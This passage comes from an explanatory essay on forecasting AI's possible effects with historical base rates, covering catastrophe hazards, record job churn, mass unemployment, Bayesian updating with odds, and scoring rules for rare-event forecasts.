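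*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* allows that AI might also prevent catastrophes, in which case simply adding AI's hazard to the background rate overstates the total. Suppose, for illustration, that AI cuts the background hazard by a quarter, from 0.02 to 0.015 a year. If AI adds 0.001 a year of its own, the total chance is 32%, compared with 38% without AI. If it adds 0.01, the chance is 45%. AI makes the world safer overall only if it adds less than the 0.005 a year that it removes.

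Some disasters also belong to two categories. A pandemic from a pathogen designed with AI is both an epidemic and an AI catastrophe, and the forecaster has to count it under just one. The causes may not be independent either. For instance, a large war might push governments to use AI weapons they hadn't tested properly. If disasters tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is lower than the table shows for the same hazards, but the worst cases are worse.

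Assuming a constant AI hazard is convenient but probably a poor choice. A hazard of 0.01 a year for 24 years adds up to 0.24, and so do two dangerous years at 0.12 each. Either way, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 is 21%. But if the two dangerous years come before 2030, nearly all the risk falls before 2030, whereas the constant hazard gives only about a 3% chance by the end of 2029. People who agree on the risk by 2050 may therefore disagree widely about how urgent the problem is.

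To get a final figure, the forecaster can take a weighted average of the rows. With the 1% background rate and weights of 60%, 30% and 10% on the three AI hazards (again illustrative), the result is 0.6 × 23% + 0.3 × 38% + 0.1 × 51%, or about 30%. Other choices in the table that include some AI hazard give results from 15% to 62%.

### Record churn in the next decade

Economic reorganisation has no agreed threshold, but a record level of occupational churn, the total change in occupations' shares of employment, is a usable one. The forecast event occurs if churn in the United States is higher between 2027 and 2037 than in any earlier interval in the series by Deming and colleagues. Their main series has 13 intervals from 1880 to 2019.

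If churn has no trend and the intervals are otherwise alike, the next interval is equally likely to take any rank from first to fourteenth, so the chance that it ranks first is 1 in 14, or about 7%. The method is attractive because it doesn't require an assumption about how churn is distributed, or even the churn figures themselves.

The intervals aren't really alike, though, because turbulent decades tend to cluster together, as do calm ones. That makes 7% too high for a decade that follows a quiet one. On the other hand, Deming and colleagues found high churn for 2010–2022, and slightly higher churn when they used another survey to extend the period to 2024. Both periods are too long to rank against ordinary decades. The interval from 1880 to 1900 is also too long, but dropping it only changes the estimate to 1 in 13, or 8%.

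None of this allows for the possibility that AI will spread faster than tractors did. Suppose a researcher lists ten technologies that businesses adopted unusually quickly and finds that record churn followed four of them. Nobody has made such a list, so the 40% is purely illustrative. The forecaster can mix the two classes:

chance of a record = weight × 40% + (1 − weight) × 7%

| Weight on the faster class (illustrative) | Chance of record churn |
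|---|---|
| 0% | 7% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 15% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 75% | 32% |

The answer more than triples between the second row and the last, so the forecast depends mostly on the weight. The weight is the chance that AI belongs with the faster technologies, which people can debate and look for evidence about. One possible figure is 35%, the chance the expert panel gave of AI being as important as agriculture or the rise of humans by 2040. Using that as the weight would make the chance of record churn 19%. But AI could become that important through science or war while most people kept the same kinds of job, so the panel's estimate is only a rough guide to the weight.

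The 40% is also uncertain, since it would come from only ten cases. A 95% range for four out of ten runs from about 15% to 70%. With a weight of 25% on this rate, that uncertainty alone would put the forecast anywhere from 9% to 23%.

### Mass unemployment in the United States

Churn can be high when jobs are plentiful, so a forecaster worried about people losing their livelihoods needs a different measure. One published estimate of the chance of massive unemployment used the annual US unemployment rate from 1948 to 2023, which averaged 5.7% and peaked at 9.7% in 1982. No year's rate came close to those in the more pessimistic forecasts about AI, so the analyst had to extrapolate.

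The analyst fitted power laws, like those for the sizes of wars, to the highest unemployment rates in the record: the top two, the top three, and so on up to all 76. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, but the unemployment data bend downwards, so very high rates are rarer than a line through the ordinary years would suggest. The analyst therefore put most weight on fits to the few highest years, which give lower probabilities.

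The calculation is easy to repeat for the eight highest years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment rate and estimated nonaccelerating inflation rate of unemployment*, these run from 8.1%, in both 2012 and 2020, to the 9.7% of 1982. A standard maximum-likelihood fit gives an exponent of about 10, so the yearly chance of unemployment of at least x% is:

(8 ÷ 76) × (8.1 ÷ x)^10

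A fit to the 17 years with at least 7% unemployment has an exponent of about 7.1. The two fits give nearly the same results just beyond the record and then diverge.

| Unemployment for the year | Yearly chance, fit to 8 years | Yearly chance, fit to 17 years |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| At least 20% | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 7,700 |
| At least 25% | 1 in 750,000 | 1 in 37,000 |

The last row looks suspect. The curve implies that such an event happens once in 750,000 years, but about a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, only fifteen years before the data begin. Starting in 1948 is defensible because official figures and economic policy were both different before then, but it excludes the one American case of the event.

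The eight years also come from only four recessions, so they aren't eight independent observations. Annual averages smooth out short shocks. The monthly rate reached 14.8% in April 2020, but the average for the year was 8.1%. A new event can also far exceed the previous record. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, nearly six times as many as the next-largest terrorist event (Clauset and Woodard, 2012, *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*).

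A reader of the unemployment estimate made the more basic objection that systems more capable than people have never existed, so a long record without them is a poor guide and will anchor people on a number that is far too low. The analyst replied that machines have been automating tasks for centuries while unemployment has stayed fairly low. The analyst still expected AI to raise the probability above the historical figure, but would give little weight to a guess about how much, and much more to a detailed quantitative model.

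The reader is right that the curve describes only how bad recessions of the familiar kind get, and a cause absent from the record can't affect its shape. Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings a 0.5% yearly chance of unemployment above 25%. The chance over ten years is then 4.9%, and adding the hazard from the historical curve raises it by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. In the catastrophe forecast, the background risk was large enough to hide the disagreement about AI, but here it is so small that the forecast depends almost entirely on the AI estimate. The objection shows that this estimate has to come from somewhere other than the curve, but it is compatible with both 0.01% a year and 5% a year.

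The analyst also pointed out that people count as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If AI did nearly everything and people stopped looking, unemployment could be close to zero in a society with hardly any jobs. People in that society could be comfortably retired or living through a disaster. A forecaster who cares about either outcome should ask about the share of adults in paid work or household income, because the unemployment rate might not reveal either one.

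Small changes of wording matter in less exotic cases as well. Metaculus, a site that collects crowd forecasts, shows related questions about American job losses before 2030 with *Will unemployed US citizens be provided with average benefits* (2025). Forecasters gave very different probabilities to three outcomes that could all appear in a headline about mass job losses. They gave a 7% chance that private employers would lay off 20 million people in one quarter, a 33% chance that unemployment among recent graduates would be at least 20% for three months, and a 50% chance that employment in knowledge-intensive industries would fall by more than 1% in a single month.

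People who bet on a forecast have to settle such details. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (Grilo, 2025) describes a bet on whether US unemployment will average more than 8% in 2027. If it does, Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause Manheim chooses, and otherwise Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause Grilo chooses. Manheim comes out ahead on average if the chance of unemployment averaging more than 8% is above one in three.

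The base rate for this bet depends on the year the data start. Since 1973, unemployment has been below 5% in twelve years for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics also gives the rate two years later. In three of those twelve cases, or 25%, the later rate was above 8%. Starting from 1948 would roughly halve that figure. So the base rate somewhat favoured Grilo when the two men made the bet in May 2025. It favours him more now, because unemployment was still 4.2% in June 2026. Since 1973, it has gone from below 5% to above 8% in a single year in only one of thirteen cases, during the pandemic.

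Manheim explained that his bet reflected pessimism about American economic policy, the risk of recession, and an expectation of rapid progress in AI. If he wins, that won't show that AI caused the unemployment. A forecast about AI's effects needs a rule for separating them from the effects of an ordinary recession. This bet sensibly avoids that problem because its outcome doesn't depend on what causes the unemployment.

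### Updating with odds

New evidence arrives every month, and the simplest way to take account of it uses odds. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the forecast unchanged.

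In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could raise US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The hypothesis here is that AI will raise it to at least 10% by May 2030, with an illustrative starting probability of 10%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reports that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found that unemployment had not risen among workers in the jobs most exposed to automation by the company's Claude models, relative to workers in less exposed jobs.

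The chance of seeing no effect by mid-2026 might be 60% if the hypothesis is true, since the rise could still come late, and 95% if it is false. Both figures are illustrative. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or 0.63, so the new odds are 0.63 to 9, a probability of 6.6%.

The same observation would be much stronger evidence against a forecast with an earlier deadline. If the hypothesis were that unemployment would reach 10% by the end of 2027, the effect should already be starting to show, so the 60% might fall to 20%. The ratio would then be 0.21, and a forecaster who began with a probability of 10% would end at about 2%. Lichtenberg argues in much the same way that the data undermine the size and timing of Amodei's original warning, but not every later version of it.

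It helps to work out beforehand what the opposite result would have meant. On the figures for the 2030 deadline, a rise in unemployment in exposed jobs had a 40% chance if the hypothesis was true and a 5% chance if it was false. A rise would therefore have been 8 times as likely under the hypothesis, and would have raised the estimate from 10% to 47%. Calm had a 91.5% chance and lowered the estimate to 6.6%, while a rise had an 8.5% chance. The average of the two updated estimates, weighted by these chances, is the original 10% (0.915 × 6.6% + 0.085 × 47%). Good news that was likely anyway should therefore lower the estimate only a little, while unexpected bad news should raise it a lot. A forecaster who would have dismissed a rise as the effect of high interest rates can't count its absence as evidence against the hypothesis.

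McCrory also found that hiring of young people had weakened in exposed jobs. If, for illustration, the chance of that is 80% when the hypothesis is true and 50% when it is false, the ratio is 1.6, and the estimate rises from 6.6% back to about 10%. We can multiply the two ratios only if the observations are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. They probably aren't, because weak hiring can keep graduates out of the unemployment figures and so help explain why unemployment is steady. Estimating one ratio for weak hiring and steady unemployment together would be safer.

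Repeated reports of the same fact need similar care. Several research groups have found little effect of AI on total employment, but many of them use the same monthly household survey. Applying the factor of 0.63 to each of three such reports would cut the estimate from 10% to under 3%, even though the second and third may contain hardly any new information.

Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which observations should trigger a reassessment. They suggest two triggers, AI systems independently completing software projects several weeks long and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would undermine the assumptions behind forecasts of slow progress. Choosing the triggers early makes it harder for forecasters to explain them away later, but they still need to estimate a likelihood ratio for each event they are forecasting. For example, an AI system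 finishing a long software project is strong evidence about programming jobs but much weaker evidence about mass death.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Updating is worthwhile only if it improves forecasts, which is hard to check for rare events. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year, a commentator who rules one out every January has a 62% chance of being right 24 years in a row. A forecaster who correctly says 2% every year will look slightly less accurate until a catastrophe occurs.

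Reputation makes this worse, because in quiet times people gain standing by never raising false alarms and lose it by raising them. By the time the event comes, the most trusted experts may be those whose method could never have warned of it. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. If ten advisers each dismiss a risk, and each would be half as likely to do so if the risk were real, treating their judgments as independent would cut a probability of 10% to about 0.01%. But if all ten are relying on the long calm, their agreement adds nothing to a forecast that already accounts for it.

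The Brier score does little to expose the commentator, even after a disaster. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, does much more. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Yearly forecast | Brier, quiet year | Brier, catastrophe | Log, quiet year | Log, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |
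| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.960 | 0.020 | 3.9 |

Over 24 years with one catastrophe, a forecaster who always says 0% gets an average Brier score of 0.042, almost the same as the 0.040 for one who always says 2%. The log score separates 0.1% from 2% clearly, and its penalty for false certainty has no limit. A forecaster who always says 0.1% gains a little on the 2% forecaster each quiet year but needs about 156 quiet years to make up for one catastrophe, whereas at a true hazard of 2% a year, catastrophes come every 50 years on average.

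The difference between a 2% forecast and a 0.1% forecast can change a decision, even though their Brier scores are almost the same. A precaution that costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $100 million is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1%, so only the 2% forecast justifies it.

However, one event gives little information under any scoring rule. Even if someone correctly gives 100 independent events a 2% chance each, there is a 13% chance that none of them will happen. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of work on AI timelines. Forecasters can address this by answering many related questions that resolve sooner. Someone who forecasts political breakdown could give yearly probabilities for 150 countries, and someone who forecasts mass death could start with epidemics that kill 100,000 people. A bad record on these questions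 would be a reason to doubt a forecaster, though a good record wouldn't prove that the forecaster understands AI.

### Signs of a bad forecast

Readers can spot some errors in a forecast before the outcome is known, such as a threshold that changes partway through. Since 1500, 51 events have each killed at least 0.1% of humanity, and that rate implies a 90% chance of another by 2050. A writer who quotes the 90% and then describes the consequences of losing 1% of humanity has more than doubled the risk of a loss that large without giving a reason. Similarly, if a writer starts using "record churn" to mean the highest since 1990 without saying so, only three earlier intervals remain to beat, and the chance of a record rises from 1 in 14 to 1 in 4.

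A reference class that someone chose after seeing the answer is harder to spot, because there is nearly always a respectable reason for the choice. For example, 1948 is a reasonable place to start the unemployment data. But counting from 1929 gives at least one year in 95 with roughly 25% unemployment, a frequency of about 1% a year, which is thousands of times the rate from the fitted curve. A forecaster should check how much the answer changes when the case just outside the boundary is included. If it changes that much, the forecast should include both versions.

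Forecasters can easily count the same reason twice when they adjust an estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives half the weight to the class of faster technologies because businesses are adopting AI quickly, which puts the chance of record churn at 24%. Adding ten more percentage points because AI is spreading fast would use that reason again. The mistake is harder to spot when two people make the adjustments, as when a forecaster adds an AI hazard to an expert's estimate of pandemic risk that already includes AI-designed pathogens. Writing one reason next to each adjustment usually exposes the overlap.

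A single number without a range is also a bad sign. The 38% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is estimated from eleven events, and the statistical uncertainty in that count alone gives a range of 23% to 58%. Reporting only the 38% makes the estimate look more precise than it is.
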